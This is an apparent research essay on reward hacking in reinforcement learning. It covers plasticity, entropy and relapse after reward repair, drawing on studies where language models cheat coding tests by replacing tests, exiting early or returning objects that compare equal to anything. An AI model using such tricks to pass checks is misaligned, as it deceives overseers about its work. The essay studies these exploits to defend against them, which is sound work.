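A policy that can no longer learn cannot learn a new exploit, so losing plasticity might incidentally protect against reward exploitation. The protection is probably weak. It does not remove exploits the policy already has, and some language models have learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, so any plasticity they had lost by then did not prevent it.

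Nobody has tested this directly. One study measured how well over-trained language models learned from rewards, but not whether they exploited them. Another measured exploitation, but its measure is too unstable to support firm conclusions, and it did not measure plasticity. Both studies also involve the variety, or entropy, of a policy's outputs, which is easy to mistake for plasticity.

### Stopping by accident

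Early stopping is a standard defence against overoptimisation. *EvalStop* (2026), a proposal for managing many training jobs on shared computers, gives the example of a run whose score on a separate benchmark peaked about 55% of the way through, while the reward model's score kept rising. A policy that lost its plasticity at that point would stay near its peak even if training continued.

The timing matters a great deal. In the earlier toy model, the chatbot learned a skill and, ten times more slowly, an exploit, and its true reward peaked at 0.51 at t = 1.8. Suppose that plasticity loss slows both kinds of learning by a factor of exp(−ct). By time t, the policy has learned only as much as a fully plastic one would have learned by time

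τ = (1 − exp(−ct))/c

which never exceeds 1/c. With c = 0.5, the true reward settles at 0.50, whereas a fully plastic policy's would fall towards −1. With c = 0.1, plasticity fades too late and the true reward ends at −0.26. With c = 2 it fades too early, and the policy ends at 0.30 with only 39% of the skill. Engineers can choose when to stop training, but they can't easily choose c.

The calculation also assumes that plasticity loss slows learning of the skill and the exploit equally, but many exploits are simpler than the skill they replace. In *Countdown-Code*, models could either solve an arithmetic puzzle or edit the files that defined and tested it, and replacing a test takes one line of code. A policy with a little plasticity left might still learn to replace the test even if it could not learn to solve the puzzle.

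Losing plasticity also does not remove an exploit. Wolf and colleagues' overoptimised policies failed to recover in later rounds of RLHF, but nobody measured whether plasticity loss was the reason.

### Entropy and plasticity

A policy's entropy at one token is −Σ p log p, summed over the possible next tokens. With two possible tokens, it is 0.69 if they are equally likely and 0.06 if one has a probability of 99%. Entropy measures how a policy behaves now, not how well it can learn.

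Engineers can raise entropy without changing the weights by raising the sampling temperature. Going from 1 to 2 takes the square root of the odds, so the 1% token appears 9% of the time. They can also change entropy through the limits that PPO and GRPO place on each training update. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, found that limiting the updates that make bad answers less likely raises entropy, while limiting those that make good answers more likely lowers it.

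Low entropy can still make a healthy network learn slowly. Suppose a policy writes a padded answer with probability p and a concise one otherwise. The average gradient on the padded answer's logit, the number that the policy converts into a probability, is

p(1 − p) × (difference in reward)

The first factor falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.01, so the policy learns to pad about 25 times more slowly. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) adds that when a group of answers becomes too similar, GRPO can barely distinguish good answers from bad ones, and training stalls. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, by which time it had stopped exploring.

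*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found, however, that performance can keep improving without a loss of entropy. A network with more freedom to change can lose more entropy. *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026) compared small and large LoRA adapters, which limit how far training can move a model. The large ones changed entropy by up to three times as much, and made entropy drop sharply in a model already specialised in mathematics.

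The best evidence that low entropy can cause an apparent loss of plasticity comes from robots. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied PPO policies that draw each movement from a bell curve. A network sets the centre of the curve, and a separate number, σ, sets its width and therefore the entropy. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, gradients grow at least as fast as 1/σ as σ shrinks, and sharpness grows like 1/σ². Halving σ would therefore double the gradient and quadruple the sharpness, and if σ kept shrinking, the usual learning rate would become too large for stable training.

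They then locked one joint of a simulated robot arm and continued training. Policies whose σ they reset to its initial value solved the changed task within 100 iterations. Policies that kept their small σ did much worse, even with an entropy bonus. On a real arm, the average score was 0.045 with the reset and about −0.01 without it. The reset didn't change the network's weights, so the narrow range of movements must have held the policy back.

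Some methods for restoring plasticity may work the same way. On a simulated walking robot whose floor kept changing, L2 regularisation prevented PPO from collapsing, but it also kept σ higher. When Grieco and colleagues trained PPO without L2 regularisation but with the same σ throughout, it performed just as well.

The theorem doesn't apply to chatbots, which choose from a list of tokens. In the padded-answer example, the average gradient shrinks as the policy becomes more certain, whereas the robot's gradient grows. The robots were also trained with correct rewards, so the experiments don't show whether restoring entropy increases exploitation.

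### When a narrow policy settles on a flaw

A policy that tries few alternatives may settle on the easiest source of reward, which can be a flaw in the reward function. *SAGE* (2025) trained an agent to rewrite search queries, but the agent began copying them unchanged. Copying earned an easy reward, so the agent stopped looking for better rewrites. *SAGE* had to penalise copying and prompt the agent to explore.

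Training on a correct reward can still narrow the range of problems a policy can solve. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with GRPO and an automatic answer check. On the Minerva benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model's first-attempt success rate rose from 11.6% to 29.4%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 66.9% to 60.7%. Most other comparisons showed the same pattern, although that share rose slightly for the 7-billion-parameter model on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition.

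The team traces the narrowing to how the policy samples its own training data. The average update for an answer is proportional to its probability, so an answer that appears half the time gets 500 times the weight of one that appears 0.1% of the time. Learning the common answers also made correct answers to other problems less likely. On Minerva, solutions that used code were initially more accurate than those in ordinary prose, but the model shifted to prose, which had worked better on the training problems.

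Nguyen and colleagues measured neither exploitation nor plasticity, and their mechanism could either increase or reduce exploitation. Training will favour an exploit that is already common over rare honest answers, but it will give a rare exploit little reinforcement if honest answers dominate.

What a policy learned before reinforcement learning can therefore matter more than how narrow the policy is. *Countdown-Code* trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to cheat. It then fine-tuned the other models on puzzle solutions of which 1.2% were cheats, and several of them learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. One of these, Qwen2.5-7B, eventually cheated in 96.3% of its answers when it always chose the most likely token, and the rate fell only to 85.0% when it sampled tokens at random. It almost always cheated by replacing the test. The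 smaller Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat without the fine-tuning, changed the puzzle's target number instead and cheated about 60% of the time with either way of choosing tokens.

Less exploration can also delay an exploit. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tracked 325 training runs on coding problems with loopholes and recorded when cheats first made up at least half of a model's answers. This happened earlier when more answers were sampled per problem, probably because a larger group is more likely to include a rare cheat.

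However, a narrow policy doesn't reliably prevent cheating. The starting rate of cheating didn't determine when cheating took over, since some models that rarely cheated at first adopted the exploit quickly, while others that cheated more took longer. Starting with the easy problems also made cheating worse.

### Over-trained models that gain less from rewards

Supervised fine-tuning can leave a model with low entropy and make it hard to train. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 100,000 mathematics examples for either 2 or 32 passes. The average entropy was 0.184 after 2 passes and 0.024 after 32. The model trained for 32 passes solved slightly more test problems on its first attempt (15.8% against 15.2%) but gained less from further attempts.

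The team then trained both versions with GRPO. The over-trained version had larger gradients throughout, but its weights moved less and its scores improved less. This may be because its gradients kept changing direction. The team used an Adam-type optimiser, which divides a running average of recent gradients by their typical size. A steady gradient of 1 therefore moves a weight by the full learning rate at every step, while a gradient that alternates between 10 and −10 moves it back and forth by about a twentieth of that.

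They repaired the over-trained model with Rejuvenation, the method mentioned earlier. Before reinforcement learning, they averaged the model's weights equally with those of the base model, which had not been fine-tuned. They then found the neurons that contributed most to the model's overconfident predictions and reset them to their base values. The table shows average scores across mathematics and other subjects.

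| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 | 7.9 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 | 4.9 |
| 32 passes, blended with the base model | not reported | 17.0 | not reported |
| 32 passes, blended and with neurons reset | 5.4 | 17.5 | 12.1 |

The gain of 12.1 makes the repair look better than it was, because the repair first cut the model's score almost in half. The final score was 2.6 points higher than without the repair, and blending alone provided 2.1 of those points. On a larger model trained to use tools, the repair raised the final average by only 1.4 points, from 52.5 to 53.9.

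The repair also raised entropy, so its success can't be attributed to restored network plasticity alone. Liu and colleagues define plasticity more broadly, as the ability to improve through reinforcement learning, which depends on both entropy and network plasticity. Their gradient measurements suggest a problem beyond low entropy, because the gradients were larger, while the simple calculation above predicts smaller ones for a policy with very low entropy.

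These experiments did not measure exploitation. The same program checked the answers during training and graded the mathematics tests, so any flaw in it would have raised both the training reward and the test scores. The over-trained model learned less from a mostly reliable reward. It might also have learned less from a flawed one, but it was in a sharper region of weight space, and in the summarisation experiments sharper regions were associated with a less accurate reward model.

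### More exploitation after cautious training?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tried to measure exploitation in *Pessimism's Paradox*. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of β, where a higher value keeps the policy closer to its reference model. They then trained each version against the average score of three reward models, using exact answers to school mathematics problems as the true reward. They report that the version with the highest β exploited the reward models most.

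| β in DPO | Exploitation score | Disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

They attribute this to a chain of causes that the measurements only weakly support: a high β lowers entropy, so the policy writes similar answers, the reward models disagree about those answers, and training exploits the disagreement. If this were right, a narrow policy would exploit more than a varied one. But all three versions had entropies of about 0.81 to 0.82 before the second stage. During that stage, the most conservative version gained a little entropy and the least conservative one lost a little. Disagreement rose by only 3% between the middle and highest β, while the exploitation score more than tripled.

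The exploitation score is unstable. Sahoo and colleagues divide each reward by the size of its starting value, subtract the true result from the proxy result, and add up the positive gaps over time. A 0.5 rise in the proxy reward adds 0.5 to the gap if the reward started at 1, but 5 if it started at 0.1. In the run with the lowest β, the gap swung to about −3 million, probably because a reward started close to zero. The score counts negative gaps as zero, although the gap was negative for most of training. By the paper's definition, a negative gap means the true reward had improved more than the proxy, which is the opposite of exploitation.

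The supporting proof in the appendix also contradicts the paper's claim that entropy falls as β rises, because it concludes that entropy rises. Either can happen, depending on the reference model. Suppose there are two possible answers and one scores a point higher. If the reference model produces them equally often, raising β from 0.5 to 2 increases the optimal policy's entropy from 0.37 to 0.66. If it produces the better-scoring answer only 10% of the time, the same change lowers entropy from 0.69 to 0.43.

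Three conditions are also too few for the statistical claim. The paper reports a perfect rank correlation between β and exploitation with p < 0.05, but three results can be ranked in only six orders, so this one would appear by chance a sixth of the time. The paper reports no repeat runs or error bars. The strength of the penalty in the second stage also depended on β, so the three versions differed in their later training as well as their starting points.

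The study is a reason to check whether conservative training prevents exploitation, but it isn't good evidence that such training causes more exploitation. It is even weaker evidence about plasticity, which the team didn't measure and mentions only as a topic for future work.

### Larger models lose plasticity later

If lost plasticity did protect against exploitation, the protection would arrive later in larger models. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, who tested how quickly language models could learn Vietnamese, fitted a formula to the point at which the decline began:

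T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

Here P is the number of parameters, excluding token embeddings, and T is the number of training tokens in units of five billion. Doubling a model's size means the decline begins after about 1.8 times as many tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after about 9 trillion tokens. The largest model trained in the study had only 314 million parameters, so the exact figure is uncertain.

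They cite earlier work that fits the prediction. One-billion-parameter models became worse at later fine-tuning after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, while 7-billion-parameter models showed no consistent decline after 2 trillion. Larger models therefore seem to lose plasticity later rather than never, and a model can lose some plasticity before reinforcement learning begins.

The team also measured the entropy of the models' attention heads, which describes how widely each head spreads its attention over earlier tokens, but not the entropy of the models' outputs. Attention entropy didn't reliably track plasticity loss. The share of heads with very low entropy rose in a 53-million-parameter model and fell in a 106-million-parameter one, though both lost plasticity.

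The measured loss of plasticity was small enough that differences between the training languages often hid it. A slowdown of that size would probably not stop a policy from learning an exploit as simple as replacing a test.

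## Can a policy drop an exploit after the reward is repaired?

So far, resistance to reward exploitation has mostly meant not learning an exploit. It can also mean abandoning one after engineers correct the reward. A policy needs plasticity to do this, because a network that can't learn will keep using the exploit. But the same plasticity lets it learn to exploit any flaw the engineers missed.

In the most detailed experiment on the subject, a language model largely stopped cheating within 20 training steps of a full correction of the reward. After a partial correction, it switched to the exploit that still worked. When the flawed reward came back, it soon cheated again. The experiment measured exploitation, not plasticity, but the speed of these changes shows that the model could still learn.

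### Changing a coding model's reward

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) trained the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on about 3,200 programming problems using GRPO. The proxy reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete test suite, and a complete suite supplied the true reward. A program could exploit the incomplete suite in three ways: returning an object that compares as equal to anything, exiting before the tests finished, or adding a file that changes how the tests run. A program counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy and below 0.1 on the true reward.

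Hacks made up a quarter of the model's programs by about step 164. At step 180, when the rate was 40%, the team copied the model and continued training each copy with a different reward, without telling the model.

Three copies each got a partial repair that fixed two of the weaknesses, and each moved to the exploit that remained. After another 60 steps, the hacking rate was 61% in the copy that could still use the equality trick, 54% in the one that could still add a file and 49% in the one that could still exit early. The remaining exploit accounted for 85–91% of the hacks in each run. All three rates were higher than the 40% at the time of the repair and not far below the 65% that the model approached with no repair. A policy with less plasticity might have kept submitting programs that no longer passed, which would have earned it little reward but wouldn't have solved the problems either.

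The team trained another copy on the true reward. Its hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, while the share of programs that passed both test suites recovered towards 49%. After 80 steps, the team brought back the original flawed reward, and hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

### What the correction left behind

Beigi and colleagues also tracked how well the model could explain exploits. They showed it a fixed set of hacks and asked whether each program solved the problem, whether a limited test suite would accept it, and how it could pass while failing the real task. Two other language models graded the replies from 0 to 5. The internal score is the share of hacks for which all three replies got at least 4. It was 0.74 when training switched to the true reward and stayed at about 0.73 afterward, even as hacking nearly disappeared.

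That score is better evidence of knowledge than of a tendency to cheat. The questions mention a limited evaluator and ask for a mechanism, so an honest code reviewer should score highly too. Among the smaller models in the study, an instruction-tuned Llama 3 had the highest score, 0.82, but hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models. Training on the true reward doesn't penalize a model for knowing how flawed tests fail, and engineers might want it to keep that knowledge.

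However, the knowledge does seem to contribute to cheating. In the original run, the score rose about 40 steps before hacking did. When the team removed the related directions from the model's internal activations, its hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while its accuracy on coding problems without an evaluator dropped only from 61% to 59%. The intervention also increased ordinary failures, so the team doesn't recommend it as a remedy.

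The fast return of hacking has a simpler possible explanation, which is that 3% of the programs were still hacks. The flawed reward therefore had examples to reinforce straight away. In the earlier padded-answer example, the average push on an exploit's logit was proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the exploit's probability. If the logit moves at that rate, the time p takes to rise from one value to another is the increase in

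2 ln(p/(1 − p)) + p/(1 − p) − (1 − p)/p

The hack rate takes about 34 units of time to rise from 3% to 25%, and about 255 to rise from 0.4% to 25%, or 7.4 times as long. The measured ratio was 164/22, or 7.5. If the untrained model hacked in about 0.4% of its programs, the leftover hacks alone could explain the whole speed-up. A fairer comparison would take a model trained only on the true reward, bring its hack rate to 3%, and then give it the flawed reward.

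### Why did random reward lower the score?

One more copy received a random number between 0 and 1 as its reward. Over 70 steps, its internal score fell from 0.74 towards 0.15, the level of an honest model, and its hack rate stayed between 4% and 7%. By contrast, blocking all three exploits left the score at 0.73. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the knowledge persists under any consistent reward but decays under an inconsistent one.

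It isn't obvious why the ability to explain an exploit should decay under a random reward. The reward doesn't depend on the answer, so its average contribution to the policy's update is zero, and it favors neither hacks nor honest programs. But it does add noise, which moves the weights at random, much like the noise in shrink-and-perturb. That could damage many abilities at once, including this one. If the model also became worse at writing correct programs, general damage would be the most likely cause.

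A KL penalty could produce the same result. If the training included one, as GRPO often does, the penalty would have been the only consistent force on the policy, pulling it back towards the original model. That would explain why the score fell to the original level and no further. In that case, training with random reward slowly moved the policy back to its earlier weights, and engineers could get the same effect much faster by loading the old checkpoint.

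### Would a weight reset erase the trace?

Nobody seems to have reset a policy's weights after repairing its reward and then measured how fast the old exploit came back. The closest test concerns unwanted abilities instead of exploits. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) pretrained a 100-million-parameter language model on English and Korean, then tried to remove its ability in Korean.

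Researchers trained a model that already knew Korean to copy the outputs of a model that had seen only English, until the two behaved almost identically. When both were then trained on Korean, the model that had known it before learned it much faster. A randomly initialised network that had copied the same outputs learned Korean at about the same pace as the English-only model. A model can therefore stop showing an ability, behave almost exactly like a model that never had it, and still relearn it much faster.

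Starting from random weights takes a lot of computation, so the team also tried shrink-and-perturb, which multiplied the old weights by 1 − α before adding noise. They applied it to a model whose Korean they had already suppressed, then trained the damaged network to copy that model's outputs until it recovered at least 95% of its performance in English or used up its training budget. With a larger α, the model relearned Korean more slowly, but the repair took more computation. An α of 0.2 was enough to slow the relearning of Korean, but removing multiplication and division from another model took at least 0.55. The amount of noise mattered much less than the shrinking. At the method's strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on filtered data, and producing it took 60–80% as much computation.

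Shrink-and-perturb slowed the return of the Korean because it erased the networks' head start. It is also a treatment for lost plasticity, so it could have sped up all learning, including the return of the Korean. The team didn't test how fast the networks learned unrelated tasks, so whether their plasticity rose is unknown.

An exploit may be harder to erase from a network than knowledge of a language. A few lines of Python can define an object that compares equal to anything, so any network that still programs well can write one. Training a partly reset network to copy a corrected policy might make it stop using the exploit, but it would still know how to. The copied outputs would also need filtering, because if 3% of them were hacks, the new network would learn to hack about 3% of the time and could relapse just as quickly as the old one.

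### The destination of the reset

Returning fully to an earlier checkpoint avoids the copying, but the result then depends on how that checkpoint tends to behave. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that fine-tuned models are elastic, meaning further training easily pushes them back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining.

Their theory compares a model to springs joined end to end, with larger datasets acting as stiffer springs. A small disturbance shifts the model's fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as fine-tuning, the same disturbance would shift the fine-tuned behaviour about 1,000 times as far. The proof depends on assumptions about how the data is distributed, which the team says need testing.

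In one experiment, Llama 2 and a small Gemma model were fine-tuned on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe replies, and then on 100 to 2,000 bad examples. Models that had seen more good examples started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The decline slowed after an initial fall, which was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

A second experiment is less convincing. The team saved checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained each on answers from the others. In all 27 comparisons, training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower training loss than the reverse, though in one pair the losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721. The earlier checkpoints' answers may have been easier to predict, in which case the lower loss wouldn't show that the model tends to revert to its earlier state.

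These experiments used supervised examples and no rewards, so applying their results to exploits is an inference. A policy corrected after cheating has gone through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then learned the exploit, then learned the correction. The correction is usually the most recent thing learned and often had the least training, so elasticity would make it the easiest to lose. Returning the policy to a recent average of its weights could remove the correction and keep the exploit. Starting each round from the SFT checkpoint, which worked best in the experiments on iterated RLHF, removes both, and the policy then learns again from the repaired reward.

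A newer theory gives a more specific reason for relapse. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive how the probability of a chosen set of answers changes during supervised fine-tuning. In their simplest case, one part of the change is proportional to

−p Σ a² + (1 − p) Σ b²

where p is the probability of an answer in the set, and a and b are the probabilities of each token within answers inside and outside it. This term pushes p down when p is high. Take a policy that gives honest answers 97% of the time and always cheats in the same way. If its honest answers all begin with the same token, the term is −0.97 + 0.03 = −0.94. If they begin with ten tokens equally often, it is −0.097 + 0.03 = −0.07. Varied honest answers should therefore make a correction more stable, although the training data also exerts its own pull.

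Huang and colleagues also predicted that a model would relearn a behaviour faster than it first learned it, even after other training had weakened it. They confirmed this for safe replies, recovery from broad misbehaviour and text sentiment. The chosen set can be any set of answers, so the same mathematics applies to a set of exploits. The result is also somewhat reassuring, because a policy that engineers have corrected once should be quicker to correct a second time.

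### Repairing the reward and restarting the policy

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, combined a reward repair with a restart. They kept the flawed reward and added a learned correction:

repaired reward = proxy reward + correction

In each round they trained a policy on the current reward, compared its behaviour with that of a reference policy, and used simulated preferences to update the correction. Their method favours lowering the reward for bad behaviour over raising it for good behaviour. On three tasks (traffic control, lockdown policy and insulin dosing), they restarted every round from the reference policy's weights.

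The final policies earned more true reward than the reference policy on all of these tasks and on a fourth, a small grid world. This shows that the repaired rewards were good, but because the policies started from scratch each time, it is little evidence about whether a policy that had learned an exploit could have dropped it. The repair also wasn't always complete. With longer training on the repaired rewards, true performance eventually fell on the insulin task, while it held steady or improved on the traffic and lockdown tasks.

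The clearest sign that a policy's starting weights matter comes from the grid world, where an agent should water tomatoes but can visit a sprinkler that makes all of them look watered. A policy that started from the reference weights never exploited the original, unrepaired reward. The exploit appeared only when the team started the policy from random weights. A random reset, the usual way to restore plasticity in small agents, would therefore have removed the protection that the reference weights provided.

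### A replay buffer that remembers the exploit

For agents with a replay buffer, resetting the weights can fail because the buffer still holds the old rewards.

Suppose a robot enters one of two rooms and stays there. In the left room it sorts parts and earns 1 point per step. In the right room it waves at a faulty sensor and earns 10 points per step. Engineers fix the sensor, so waving now earns nothing, and they reset the policy and the critic. But the replay buffer holds a million transitions, and 5% of them still record waving with the old reward of 10.

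The new critic trains on random samples from this buffer. Its prediction for waving depends on the rewards recorded for waving, and the other 95% of the data doesn't dilute them. With a discount factor of 0.99, the critic values the left room at 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 and the right room at 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000, so the policy goes right. A more plastic critic would reach the same wrong ranking sooner.

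New experience corrects the error slowly. Each step of waving now adds a transition with a reward of 0 and pushes the oldest transition out of the buffer. The policy will prefer the left room once the average recorded reward for waving drops below 1. If the old waving transitions are spread evenly through the buffer, that takes about 310,000 steps. If they made up 1% of the buffer instead of 5%, it would still take about 83,000 steps.

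Relabelling fixes this. Before training resumes, the engineers recompute the reward for every stored transition using the corrected function, which changes the 50,000 old rewards from 10 to 0. The new critic then learns that waving is worthless without the robot having to try it again. This is better than emptying the buffer, which would discard the evidence against waving along with everything the robot had learned about sorting.

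Relabelling also works better with a reset than without one. If the engineers keep the old critic, it still predicts 1,000 for the right room. Its next target is 0 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 990, then about 980. The prediction takes about 230 such rounds to fall below 100.

| | Old rewards in the buffer | Relabelled buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Old critic | Still predicts 1,000 for waving | Falls below 100 after about 230 rounds |
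| Reset critic | Relearns 1,000 for waving | Learns that waving is worth 0 |

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) introduced this kind of relabelling for robots that learn from human comparisons. Its reward model changes whenever new comparisons arrive, so the algorithm relabels the whole buffer after each update. Relabelling clearly improved walking in a simulated four-legged robot, averaged over ten runs. The experiment measured true reward, but it included no resets and did not test plasticity.

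The same study includes a real exploit, in which a simulated two-legged walker earned the maximum score from a hand-written reward by walking on one leg. PEBBLE used 200 human comparisons to train a walker that walked on both legs. However, that walker learned from human feedback from the start, so it never had to abandon the one-legged gait.

Relabelling can't correct errors in the new reward. If the corrected sensor still gave 3 points for some other trick, relabelling would write that error into every matching transition in the buffer, and a freshly reset critic would learn to value the trick without any exploration. The robot would then switch to that trick, just as the coding model switched to the remaining flaw after its partial repair.

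### Exploits in training data and notes

A chatbot's old answers can persist even without a replay buffer, because developers often reuse them to train its successors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how this reuse can pass a rewarded habit on to later models. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, that reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

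OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered such words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never launched with the personality. Its supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data contained many examples of these mentions, so returning it to its SFT checkpoint might not have removed them. OpenAI found the cause only after training began, so the old reward may also have contributed, and the case doesn't show how much of the effect came from the data alone.

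An agent can also keep an exploit in its written memory. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* tested this with the word game Wordle, in which the agent could cheat by finding the hidden solution. Three models each played 20 series of ten games and kept a memory of earlier games. They often needed several games to discover the exploit, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again. The weights never changed during these games, so resetting them wouldn't have removed the exploit from memory, and engineers would have to clear that too.
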